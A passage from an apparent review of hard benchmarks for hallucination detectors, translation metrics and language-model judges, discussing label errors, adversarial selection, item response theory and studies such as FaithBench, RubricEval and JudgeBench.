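| Qwen 2.5 72B | no | 81.0% | 58.3% | 22.7 |
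| Bespoke-MiniCheck | no | 79.4% | 55.7% | 23.7 |

Scores fell just as far for detectors that had no part in the selection, so the low scores aren't merely an artefact of testing the five selectors on cases they helped select. Either the cases are hard for detectors of that generation in general, or many of the labels are wrong.

The disputed classes, benign and questionable, don't explain much of the detectors' low scores on FaithBench. When Tamber and colleagues left out summaries in those classes and used the majority label, HHEM-2.1-Open scored only 0.6 points higher than in the original test. GPT-4o gained about six points, though some of that may come from changes to its prompt. The best combination of detector and prompt they tried reached only 68.8%.

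Tamber and colleagues also built FaithJudge, a judge that sees the annotators' marks on the other nine summaries of the same passage. With o3-mini it reached 84.0%. No judge could predict random labels that well, so the annotators must have applied fairly stable standards, though those standards could still be wrong. Summaries of one passage tend to repeat the same claims, so a judge that has seen an annotator's mistake about a claim can copy it. Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong annotations in FaithBench.

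### Cases with no clear answer

The definition of "benign" depends on what a reader would accept, and "questionable" depends on whom one asks. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that annotators can't apply such definitions consistently. Their dataset, VeriGray, defines the classes by what it takes to verify a sentence. A sentence is faithful if the document alone implies it, "Out-Dependent" if the document implies it only when combined with reliable outside knowledge, and "Ambiguous" if two readings of the text lead to different labels.

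In one example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963. The summary describes this as winning the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would call that fully supported, but someone who doesn't know that the winner receives a green jacket couldn't verify it.

VeriGray has 2,044 sentences from summaries of FaithBench passages, and newer models such as GPT-5 wrote some of the summaries. Annotators labeled about 9% of the sentences Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% Ambiguous, so most of the uncertainty was about whether a summary may use outside knowledge rather than about what its wording meant. Annotators had to find a web page that supported each Out-Dependent sentence, which makes that label easier to check than FaithBench's "benign".

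Ding and colleagues dispute some FaithBench labels on which all the annotators agreed. One summary dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage said only that it was the prize's 46th year. The annotators labelled this "consistent". Another summary said Turkey claimed that a jet had ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace, but the passage said "its airspace". The annotators labelled this "unwanted", while Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous. Most readers would probably take "its" to mean Turkey's, so the annotators' label seems defensible here. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often FaithBench's labels are wrong.

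*FaithLens* (2025) cites a study by Seo and colleagues, who found that 9.1% of the examples in two fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. Selecting cases on which scorers disagree probably raises both shares. For example, if 9% of ordinary cases are ambiguous, and scorers disagree on 60% of those but only 20% of clear cases, then 23% of the disputed cases will be ambiguous.

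When Ding and colleagues removed the unsure cases, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, and Bespoke-MiniCheck reached 60.8%. GPT-5 had a small advantage because it was one of five models used to send labels back to the annotators for review when the models disagreed with them, so some of the annotators' corrections may have moved towards its answers. On the full data, every language model that Ding and colleagues prompted with the definitions missed most of the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences.

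### Errors that people wrote

A tester can also select cases without using scorers, so that the set can include errors every metric misses. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) paid people to insert one error into the reference summary of a news article, changing as little as possible. In one of the 889 pairs, a quota of "homegrown" footballers became a quota of "foreign" ones. The instructions specified one of seven types of error for 693 pairs, and the writers chose freely for the other 196.

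Ma and colleagues measured each metric's consistency and discriminability. Consistency is the share of these contrastive pairs that the metric orders correctly. Discriminability, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, usually of a different article. Suppose a metric gives the faithful and unfaithful summaries of one article 0.9 and 0.8, and those of another 0.5 and 0.4. Its consistency is 100%, but its AUC is 75% because the second article's faithful summary scores below the first article's unfaithful one. No single threshold therefore separates faithful from unfaithful summaries.

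| Metric (693 pairs with a specified error type) | Consistency | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% (1st of 12) | 60.1% (5th) |
| CoCo | 90.8% (2nd) | 56.4% (7th) |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% (4th) | 71.5% (1st) |
| Q² | 65.7% (11th) | 64.2% (2nd) |

The most discriminative metrics thus tended not to be the most consistent. BARTScore would be good for picking the more faithful of two summaries of an article, but poor for deciding whether a single summary is safe to publish. FaithBench tests the second ability. Ties may explain part of Q²'s low consistency, since consistency counts a tied pair as a failure and the AUC counts it as half a success. Some of the original summaries already contained errors, so the "faithful" class isn't entirely faithful. This weakens the AUC but not consistency, because the altered version of each summary is still worse than the original.

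Letting writers choose the type of error affected how many metrics preferred the original summary. When the instructions specified the type, one writer replaced a building's elevator shaft with a staircase, and nine of 12 metrics preferred the original. Another writer, free to choose, changed "communal elevator shaft" to "private elevator shaft". Only four metrics preferred the original, because spotting this error requires inferring that several businesses in the building use the elevator. A summarisation model gave the altered summaries much lower probabilities than its own output, so these pairs, like the edited items in ACES, may not resemble real errors. FaithBench's hallucinations, in contrast, are real model output.

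### RubricEval

Tests of instruction following often break an instruction into separate yes-or-no criteria, called rubrics, such as whether a list runs from the oldest book to the newest. A language-model judge then checks the response against each one. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested such judges. They took 20,685 rubrics, which people had written or verified, from existing benchmarks and generated the responses with nine open models. Language models did the rest of the selection and labelling in three steps:

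1. Four judges from different companies (DeepSeek-V3.2-exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) mark all the rubrics for a response in one pass. Rubrics on which they agree drop out.
2. The same four judge each remaining rubric separately and give reasons. If they now agree, the case goes into the easy set with their verdict as its gold label.
3. Two arbiters, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' reasons and rule on the cases still in dispute. If the arbiters agree, the case goes into the hard set, and otherwise it drops out.

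This produced 3,486 cases, 2,034 easy and 1,452 hard. The judges had at first disagreed even on the easy ones. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the models.

| Judge | Part in making the set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | one of the four judges | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | none | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | close relative of one of the four | – | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | one of the four judges | – | 63.1% |
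| Qwen3-235B | none | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | none | – | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | arbiter | – | 73.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | none | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | none | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | arbiter | – | 84.8% |

The judges used to select the hard set scored low on it mostly because of how the cases were chosen. These judges disagreed with each other on every case in the set, so they couldn't all do well on it. GPT-4o wasn't used in the selection, so its drop from 84.4% to 56.0% is better evidence that the cases are difficult.

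The size of that fall is harder to interpret because the easy set's labels are the four judges' unanimous verdicts. A model that makes the same errors as the judges is marked correct. GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% on a sample of the easy set, but that score mainly measures how reliably the model repeats its own verdicts.

The procedure also affects one of Pan and colleagues' main findings, that judging one rubric at a time is more accurate than marking the whole checklist at once. Every case was included because checklist marking had produced a disagreement, and the easy labels came from judging one rubric at a time. With reasons included, the advantage of judging rubrics separately was 16 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 for Qwen2.5-32B on the easy sample. On the hard sample, where the four judges had disagreed under both methods, the advantage was 4 and 5 points, which is probably a fairer estimate.

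### An arbiter at the top of the table

To test the labelling procedure, Pan and colleagues had two annotators label 253 cases on which judges had disagreed. GPT-4.1 then edited each response to change the correct verdict, and the annotators checked the edits, bringing the total to 506 cases. When the four judges agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. On the disputed cases, their majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, o3 alone 79.9%, and the two arbiters 85.4%.

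In a second check, this time of the finished benchmark, people agreed with only 85.0% of the labels in a random sample of 160 cases from the easy and hard sets. If the easy labels were 96.6% accurate and the hard ones 85.4%, agreement on a proportional sample should have been about 92%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The edited responses may have made the reference set too easy, because GPT-4.1 had been told to break or satisfy one particular rubric. Some of the human verdicts in the second check may also be wrong, but the 85.4% estimate for the hard set looks too high.

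A case could enter the hard set only if o3, as arbiter, agreed with its label. When tested as a candidate, o3 judged the same cases, this time without the other judges' reasons, and reached the same verdict about 85% of the time. Its score therefore measures how well it agrees with itself in two settings. Where its ruling as arbiter was wrong, o3 gains a point by repeating the mistake, while a judge that gets the case right is marked wrong. If 85.4% of the labels are correct, a faultless judge would also score about 85%.

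So the hard set can't establish that o3 is better than Gemini 3 Pro, which came within two points without that advantage. Gemini 3 Pro is slightly ahead on macro-F1, the benchmark's other measure, at 79.5% to 79.1%. The result doesn't show that o3 is a bad judge either. Being an arbiter doesn't guarantee a high score, since DeepSeek-R1 was also one and scored only 73.6%. The other judges' reasons may have influenced R1 more than o3. People labeled the disputed cases in the reference set, so o3's score of 79.9% on those cases is better evidence that it judges well. No other single judge scored as high on them.

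Wrong labels are less likely to explain the lowest scores. If 15% of the hard labels are wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated to GPT-4o's own, correcting them would raise its score from 56% to only about 59%. Even if 30% are wrong, its score would rise to only about 65%. GPT-4o is poor at these cases, but they make up only 7% of the rubrics that Pan and colleagues started with, so the score doesn't measure how well it usually judges.

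Another 17,199 rubrics dropped out, probably most of them because the four judges agreed immediately. If 15,000 dropped out for that reason, and 3.4% of those verdicts were wrong, as in the reference set, the discarded cases include about 500 errors shared by all four judges, equal to a third of the number of cases in the hard set. The true error rate may well be lower, because the reference cases came from disputes. People could estimate it by labeling a few hundred randomly chosen cases on which the judges agreed.

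## Does a harder test rank better?

People who build hard test sets usually give two reasons: hard cases reveal failures, and they separate systems that all do well on ordinary cases. Stress benchmarks exist for the first reason. The second is a claim about ranking and needs its own evidence. For example, GPT-4o's 56% on RubricEval's hard set shows that it often fails on these cases, but the score is so close to guessing that it leaves hardly any room for a worse judge to score lower.

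Most of the evidence on this question comes from tests of models that answer questions or translate, rather than tests of scorers. It is still relevant because a scorer that orders contrastive pairs is also marked right or wrong, but how far the results apply to scorers is uncertain.

### Difficulty and information

Item response theory is a statistical framework that testing experts developed to measure human ability. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. In the common two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

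P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

When a test-taker's ability equals an item's difficulty, the probability P of a correct answer is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises with ability around that point. A program estimates ability, difficulty and discrimination from a table showing which test-takers got which items right.

The information in an item, a² × P × (1 − P), measures how precisely θ can be estimated from one answer to it. With a = 1, an item that matches the test-taker's ability gives 0.25. An item three units too hard gives about 0.045, so it takes five or six such items to replace one that matches. Items with a higher a lose information faster as the mismatch grows. With a = 2, the matching item gives 1 and the one three units too hard gives 0.01.

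An item that every model fails doesn't affect the ranking. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) therefore removed 1,685 of 20,986 items before fitting their model, all of them items on which every language model had given the same answer. Most were items that all the models got right. The few that all of them got wrong were useless for ranking, but such items may be the most important finding of a stress benchmark, since they can reveal an error that no available scorer detects.

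Guessing makes hard items even less useful. On pairs, where a guess is right half the time, a scorer's accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × P. The table shows how many items two test-takers with abilities 1 and 2 need before the gap between their scores equals its 95% margin of error. The calculation assumes a = 1 and independent errors.

| Items | Accuracy without guessing | Items needed | Accuracy on pairs | Pairs needed |
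|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −2) | 95% and 98% | 280 | 98% and 99% | 570 |
| Matching (b = 1.5) | 38% and 62% | 30 | 69% and 81% | 94 |
| Hard (b = 5) | 2% and 5% | 280 | 51% and 52% | 8,900 |

If scorers could not get answers right by guessing, a test that is too hard would be exactly as bad as one that is too easy. When scorers order pairs, a test that is too hard is far worse, because lucky guesses hide the small difference in ability. Under this model, the most informative pair is one that a scorer orders correctly about 81% of the time. For a question with three options, the figure is about 73%.

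In the model, a scorer guesses when a pair is too hard for it, but real scorers sometimes do worse than guessing. BLEU, for example, did far worse on the undertranslation pairs in ACES. Such pairs can separate scorers very well if some scorers don't share the weakness.

Difficulty alone doesn't determine an item's discrimination, which is how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examined the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Average accuracy per item was only 17%, yet many items had moderate to high discrimination. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that the mathematics subjects in MMLU, an older exam-style benchmark, were hard but separated models poorly. One cause of low discrimination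 is a wrong answer key, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found in many of the low-discrimination items.

### Keeping only what a model finds hard

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines how a ranking changes when a model's errors decide which items stay in the test. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is unusually thorough. Each of its 18 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, was used in turn as the "adversary" for selecting items.

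There were four datasets. MNLI and SNLI ask how one sentence relates to another, with three possible answers, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The selection procedure was a modified version of AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples in rounds:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the training data, then use it to turn every example into a list of numbers.
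2. Split the training examples at random, many times over. On each split, train a weak classifier on one part to predict the right answer from those numbers, and apply it to the other part and to all the test examples.
3. For each example, calculate the share of these predictions that were correct, and remove the example if the share reaches a set threshold.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples until a round removes few training examples.

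The modification was to exclude the test examples from the classifiers' training data. In most cases, the first round alone removed more than half of the test examples. All 18 models were trained separately in the ordinary way, then evaluated on each filtered test.

Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. On the version filtered with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45% (guessing gives 33%). The order of the models also changed with the adversary. On the two common-sense tests, scores fell less and stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the order again depended on the adversary.

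Noise explains some of this, as Phang and colleagues recognise. After filtering, the MNLI scores were bunched between about 35% and 45%. If 500 items remained, a score of 40% would have a margin of error of ±4.3 points, an interval almost as wide as the whole range. By the calculation above, a test with three options works best when models get about 73% right, so the full MNLI test was only somewhat too easy for most of them, and filtering made it too hard.

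When the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose. Noise alone would have moved some of these models up. Suppose models A and B each get 80% of items right, and a tester uses A as the adversary, keeping only the items it gets wrong. A now scores 0%. B scores 80% if its errors are independent of A's, but only 40% if it shares 60% of them. B's new score therefore depends mostly on how many of A's errors it shares.

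The two-parameter model can't represent this. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that it assumes a more capable model has a better chance on every item, but in practice models also differ in which items they do better on. An item can therefore be hard for one family of models and of ordinary difficulty for another.

Something similar seems to happen when people write the hard items. For ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, writers tried to fool a particular model and saw immediately whether they had succeeded. In the second and third rounds they targeted RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance on those items, while most other models scored about at chance. The evidence is thin because only two of the 18 models had been targets.

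The filtered tests also had less reliable labels. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test example, and the majority label was used as the gold label. Annotators agreed less on the examples that survived filtering, and agreement fell further as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Whatever the reason, a model can rank lower for giving the label that two annotators chose instead of the one that three chose. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for disputed examples and scoring models on how well they predict the full distribution of human answers. Using several adversaries together might reduce the bias against any one model, but every adversary they tried selected disputed examples.

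### Difficult texts in translation

Work on translation in 2025 suggests the opposite. It responded to a test that had become too easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* reports that human raters at WMT in 2024 nearly always gave the best system for each language between 90 and 100 points out of 100. Scores that high leave little room to separate the leading systems.

In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) looked for texts that are harder to translate. A language model listed about 3,200 topics and found short English texts on them through Google. Three systems translated each text, and a language-model judge scored the translations. The search kept drawing texts from the topics that looked hardest, while still trying new ones. The hardest topic it found was the difference between a prison and a jail, and several other hard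 topics came from property law.

The difficult texts did better than random ones on all four measures, though the search was designed to raise one of them, average difficulty. Systems next to each other in the ranking also differed more in their scores, a statistical test separated them more clearly, and their order agreed better with the order on the whole collection. These results are encouraging but limited, because the search covered only three translation systems, which can come in only six orders, and the researchers treated the order on the whole collection as the correct one.

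Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) provide a stricter test in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, using human ratings for nine language pairs from WMT's 2023 contest. They chose small subsets of texts in several ways and compared the ranking of the systems on each subset with the ranking on all the texts. The table shows how much data each method needed to match random selection.

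| Texts chosen for | Data needed if translations exist | Data needed if only the source text exists |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 100% | 100% |
| Difficulty: low average metric score | 85% | 107% |
| Difficulty × discrimination | 87% | 92% |
| Metric scores that vary between systems | 81% | 97% |
| Translations that differ from each other | 77% | 79% |
| Metric scores that rank systems as the full set does | 71% | 90% |

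Selecting texts by difficulty helped when metrics could score actual translations, but every other method except difficulty × discrimination helped more. It did slightly worse than random selection when a program had to predict difficulty from the source text alone. Difficulty did best of the five methods when the researchers selected whole documents, but they advise against selecting by difficulty alone because difficult texts tend to take longer to annotate, and selecting them disadvantages any system whose own translations helped identify them.

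Some ways of making texts harder barely change the gaps between systems. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, replaced words in English texts so that a difficulty estimator would rate them as harder. One sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report became one about an odd old man who insulted Marta at the market. The average quality score of the translations fell from 0.93 to 0.82, but the three systems' scores fell by similar amounts (0.09, 0.11 and 0.13), so the gap between any two changed by at most 0.04. People rated the grammaticality of the altered texts at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the originals. The study measured difficulty and did not test whether the new texts rank systems better.

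### Hard for everyone or hard for one

Targeting explains much of the disagreement between these results. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a text, tests it on a translation system, and revises it up to ten times to make that system fail. The table gives the average quality of translations into five languages, estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 by a trained metric and a language-model judge.

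| Texts aimed at | Google Translate | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system (ordinary WMT texts) | 85.6 | 89.3 | 89.9 | 89.2 |
| Google Translate | 45.1 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 60.4 | 54.6 | 68.8 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1 | 65.8 | 58.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 57.1 |
| All four together | 53.3 | 59.4 | 63.1 | 62.4 |

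Gemma 3 drops from second place to last on texts aimed at it, almost six points behind Google Translate. Gemini 2.0 Flash drops from first to third on texts aimed at it. On texts aimed at all four systems, the best and worst systems stay the same, but Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were practically tied on ordinary texts, are three points apart.

Even those texts don't allow a fair comparison with systems outside the four targets. o4-mini, which was not a target, led the best of the four by 2 points on ordinary texts and by 13 on the texts aimed at all four. Part of the larger lead may be real, but the scores aren't enough to tell how much. The researchers say that texts aimed at one system can't support a fair comparison. They suggest attacking each system separately and comparing the worst results, meaning each system's score on the texts aimed at it. By that measure, Gemini 2.0 Flash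 is again the best of the four, with 58.9.

Xu and colleagues averaged difficulty over all three of their systems, while AFLite relied on one adversary at a time. Translations for Xu and colleagues' five hardest topics still averaged between about 60 and 79 points out of 100, so scores were no longer near the maximum but were still far from the minimum. On MNLI, the strongest adversary pushed every model close to chance. Both findings can therefore hold, because moderate difficulty that all the systems face makes an overly easy test more informative, while extreme or targeted difficulty makes a test less informative.

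A search for difficult texts can also end up targeting the scorer that guides it. When Xu and colleagues guided the search with only MetricX, a trained metric, MetricX's difficulty scores rose from 17.3 to 20.1 between step 2,000 and step 20,000, while the language-model judge's fell from 6.5 to 5.7. The search had increasingly found texts that MetricX scored low for reasons that did not affect the judge's scores. Averaging the two scorers reduced the problem. Such texts are a poor choice for ranking translation systems, but they would be a good place to look for failures in MetricX.

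### When the test-takers are scorers

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory directly to scorers in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*. They had seventeen fairly small language models choose one of five grades for students' short science answers, and used experts' grades as gold labels. They then sorted the answers into five groups by estimated difficulty.

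On one of the two datasets, OpenChat-3.5 correctly graded 67% of the answers in the second-hardest group, while Llama-3.1-8B got almost none right. In the hardest group, OpenChat-3.5 got only 13% right, so its lead over Llama could be no more than 13 points. This fits the theory, but difficulty was estimated from the same models' errors, so low scores in the hardest group were partly inevitable.

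The hardest group still showed how the models fail. The models increasingly graded correct, contradictory or irrelevant answers as "partially correct". A developer could try to fix this with clearer grading instructions, even though the same answers would be nearly useless for choosing a grader.

To look for wrong labels, Land and Bikel collected 114 models' answers to three sets of factual questions and four benchmarks for judges and reward models. They used a four-parameter item response model, which adds a ceiling d to the probability of a correct answer. If a label is right, very able models should nearly always agree with it, so d should be close to 1. If it is wrong, agreement should fall as ability rises. They fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the items that d = 0 fitted better.

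The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it examined. GPT-5.4, combining the judgements of several strong models, classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. These judgements may share mistakes with the models that produced the flags. In RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the method flagged 32% of the hard chat pairs but only 15% of the easy ones. The hard pairs compare a short answer with a longer, more detailed one that contains an error, and sometimes the longer answer is arguably still better. The method flagged only 3% of the hard mathematics pairs, so a benchmark can be difficult without having many bad labels.

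A better scorer is more likely to be marked wrong on a mislabelled pair. Suppose one scorer really orders 95% of pairs correctly and another 85%. If 30% of the labels are wrong, and the scorers are as accurate on those pairs as on the rest, their measured scores are 68% and 64%. The better scorer still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 4. The order can also reverse if one scorer shares the benchmark's mistakes. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on these benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. At those rates, the flagged pairs alone would give it a lead of about 13 points on RM-Bench's hard chat pairs. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, but they could not check because they had no access to the data.

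Land and Bikel's method has a limitation that matters especially for stress benchmarks. If weak scorers guess and strong scorers all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the statistics can't distinguish this serious shared failure from a wrong label. People have to read the items to tell which it is, so Land and Bikel treat the flags as a list for review.

No one has tested whether moderately hard cases rank scorers better than ordinary ones. According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), studies that apply item response theory to judges have mostly examined whether the judges are reliable and agree with people. A direct test would use cases with human-checked labels, estimate their difficulty with one group of scorers, and rank a different group separately on the easy, middling and hard cases. Neither Cong and colleagues nor Land and Bikel did this. Some benchmarks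 for judges include hard subsets, such as RubricEval's and the two in JUDGEREVA, but that doesn't show whether harder cases rank scorers better.

It is also unclear which order of scorers should count as correct in such a test. The translation studies used the order on the full set, but a scorer can be good on ordinary cases and bad on hard ones, so the order on the hard set may differ for a real reason. Splitting the hard cases at random into two halves and ranking the scorers on each would help show whether it does. If the two halves give different orders, the order on the hard set is mostly noise. If they give the same order but the full set gives another, either the scorers rank differently on hard cases or the hard labels share a consistent error, and only people reading the cases can tell which.

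## Judges tested on verifiable answers and planted errors: JudgeBench and JUDGEREVA

It is often unclear how a hard case should be labeled, but a calculation is either right or wrong, even when it is hard. Two recent tests of language-model judges rely on this kind of certainty. JudgeBench uses questions with an answer key, so a program can tell which of two answers is correct. JUDGEREVA pairs a sound answer with a copy that has an error planted in it.

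### A polished answer to the wrong request

Earlier tests mostly compared judges' verdicts with people's preferences, but people often disagreed. On two popular datasets, they agreed with each other only 66% and 63% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of outputs in which the right choice depends less on taste. In each pair, only one output follows the instruction, though the other often reads better.

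To make the largest group of adversarial pairs, the team searched a dataset for a second instruction that resembled the original but asked for something else. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the second. For example, if the original asks for three reasons to visit Lisbon and the second asks for a three-day itinerary, the judge has to prefer three plain reasons to a well-written itinerary.

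The team also applied adversarial filtering. Four ChatGPT-based judges compared each candidate pair in both orders, and the team dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. ChatGPT's low scores on the remaining pairs therefore result partly from this filtering, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. The labels seem reliable, since expert annotators agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs.

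GPT-4 scored 93.5% on 100 "natural" pairs, taken from existing datasets and cleaned up, but only 73.1% on the 319 adversarial ones. The best prompt raised its adversarial score to 82.8%. That prompt told GPT-4 to prioritize the instruction and to write its own answer and a list of criteria before judging. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less, because the reasoning often focused on the surface qualities of the better-written output. Two reward models and a preference model did worse than guessing on the adversarial pairs, scoring between 31% and 38%.

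### Two answers from one model

LLMBar tests whether a judge notices that an answer is off the point. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, test whether it can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one when the question is hard. They made their pairs in three steps:

1. Collect hard questions whose answers a program can check: college exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems.
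2. Have GPT-4o answer each question several times, and check every answer.
3. Keep the questions that GPT-4o answered both correctly and incorrectly, and pair a correct answer with an incorrect one.

The checking programs sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its format, and a judge could have spotted such an answer by its layout. The team therefore had a second model mark the answers too, and dropped any on which the model and the program disagreed. This left 350 pairs.

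Using one model for both answers removes style as a clue. If the correct answers came from a strong model that used headings and short summaries, and the incorrect ones from a weaker model that wrote long paragraphs, a judge could score well by choosing answers with headings, without checking the reasoning. It might also favour answers from its own model family. Neither preference helps when GPT-4o writes both answers. The incorrect answers are also harder to spot because they come from a capable model.

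Correct and incorrect answers from one model could still differ in length. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) checked this in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. Among pairs with clearly unequal lengths, the correct answer was the longer one half the time, so a judge gains nothing by preferring long answers.

The method puts GPT-4o, which generated the responses, at a disadvantage as a judge, because every pair comes from a question it got wrong at least once. This makes the selection mildly circular. To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues made another 270 pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the share of pairs that each judge got right.

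| Judge | Pairs written by GPT-4o | Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 7.7 points on the pairs GPT-4o wrote and trails it by 9.1 points on the pairs Claude wrote. The three judges that wrote neither set rank in the same order on both. Either set can therefore be used to compare judges that didn't write it, but not to compare the model that wrote it with other judges.

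### Choosing correctly in both orders

Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, so each judge in the original study judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. It passed a pair if it chose the correct answer both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts counted as wrong.

Tan and colleagues compare these scores with a guessing baseline of 50%, and describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than guessing. But that baseline suits only a judge whose guess about a pair stays the same when the order changes. A judge that guesses afresh each time is right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0%. If GPT-4o recognised the correct answer in a share x of the pairs and guessed afresh on the rest, its score would be x + 0.25 × (1 − x), and a score of 56.6% would mean that x was about 42%. Inconsistency,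 rather than a preference for incorrect answers, may also explain why PandaLM, a model trained to judge, scored only 13.1%.

A judge can also pass by solving the problem itself and choosing the answer that matches. When Tan and colleagues had the models solve the questions directly, GPT-4o got 54.6% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.6%, almost the same as their scores as judges. Programming was an exception, since Claude solved 88% of those problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. JudgeBench therefore mostly measures problem solving, and it may not predict how well a model judges essays or advice. It was also bound to become easier as models got better at exam questions.

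### How far JudgeBench has been used up

The best judge in the original study was o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, at 80.9%. In September 2026, Li, Miao and colleagues published results for newer judges on the same 350 pairs.

| Judge | Score on the GPT-4o pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% |
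| JEV | 78.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because each judge saw each pair in only one order, which is more lenient. But the GPT-6, GPT-5 and Claude models ran at low reasoning effort. On the pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-6 Astra scored about 95%.

Some of the errors counted against GPT-6 are probably errors in the labels. One of the researchers judged every pair that GPT-6 or JEV got wrong according to the answer key, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. The two judges disagreed on 69 pairs. Their scores imply that JEV matched the key on nine of these, but it matched the researcher's choice on only one. At least eight of GPT-6's 24 errors are therefore doubtful, and the headroom may be less than five points.

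JudgeBench can still reveal weaknesses in cheaper judges, which people use for large volumes of grading. JEV is a commercial judge that returns only a verdict and its probabilities, at less than 1% of GPT-6's price. The two tied at 92.5% on a sample of more ordinary pairs, but JEV was 14.6 points behind on JudgeBench. LLMBar also still exposes a weakness in JEV, which matched GPT-6 on the natural pairs but trailed it by 18.2 points on those made from neighbouring instructions.

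The test quickly became outdated because its incorrect answers are mistakes that 2024 models made, and newer models can recognize them. Tan and colleagues designed the procedure so that others could repeat it with new questions, but it requires questions that the generating model sometimes gets wrong, and these become harder to find as models improve.

### Making the wrong answers more attractive

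Another way to renew the test is to keep the questions and rewrite the incorrect answers. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for qualities that mislead a judge. A "teacher" model starts with seven known biases and rewrites incorrect answers to appeal to one of them, for example by making the answers longer. The judge under test compares the answers in each pair and explains its verdict. The teacher then reads the explanations of the wrong verdicts and names any new bias it finds, such as a preference for novel information.

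This search relies on the judge's own errors, so testing the judge on the same pairs would be circular. Lai and colleagues avoided this by searching for biases in one dataset, RewardBench, and testing them on another, JudgeBench. They counted a bias as valid if adding it to JudgeBench's incorrect answers raised the judge's error rate. Because any increase was enough, about half of all biases with no real effect would pass by chance. The search found between 14 and 48 valid biases in each of seven small judges, and those totals probably include some with no real effect.

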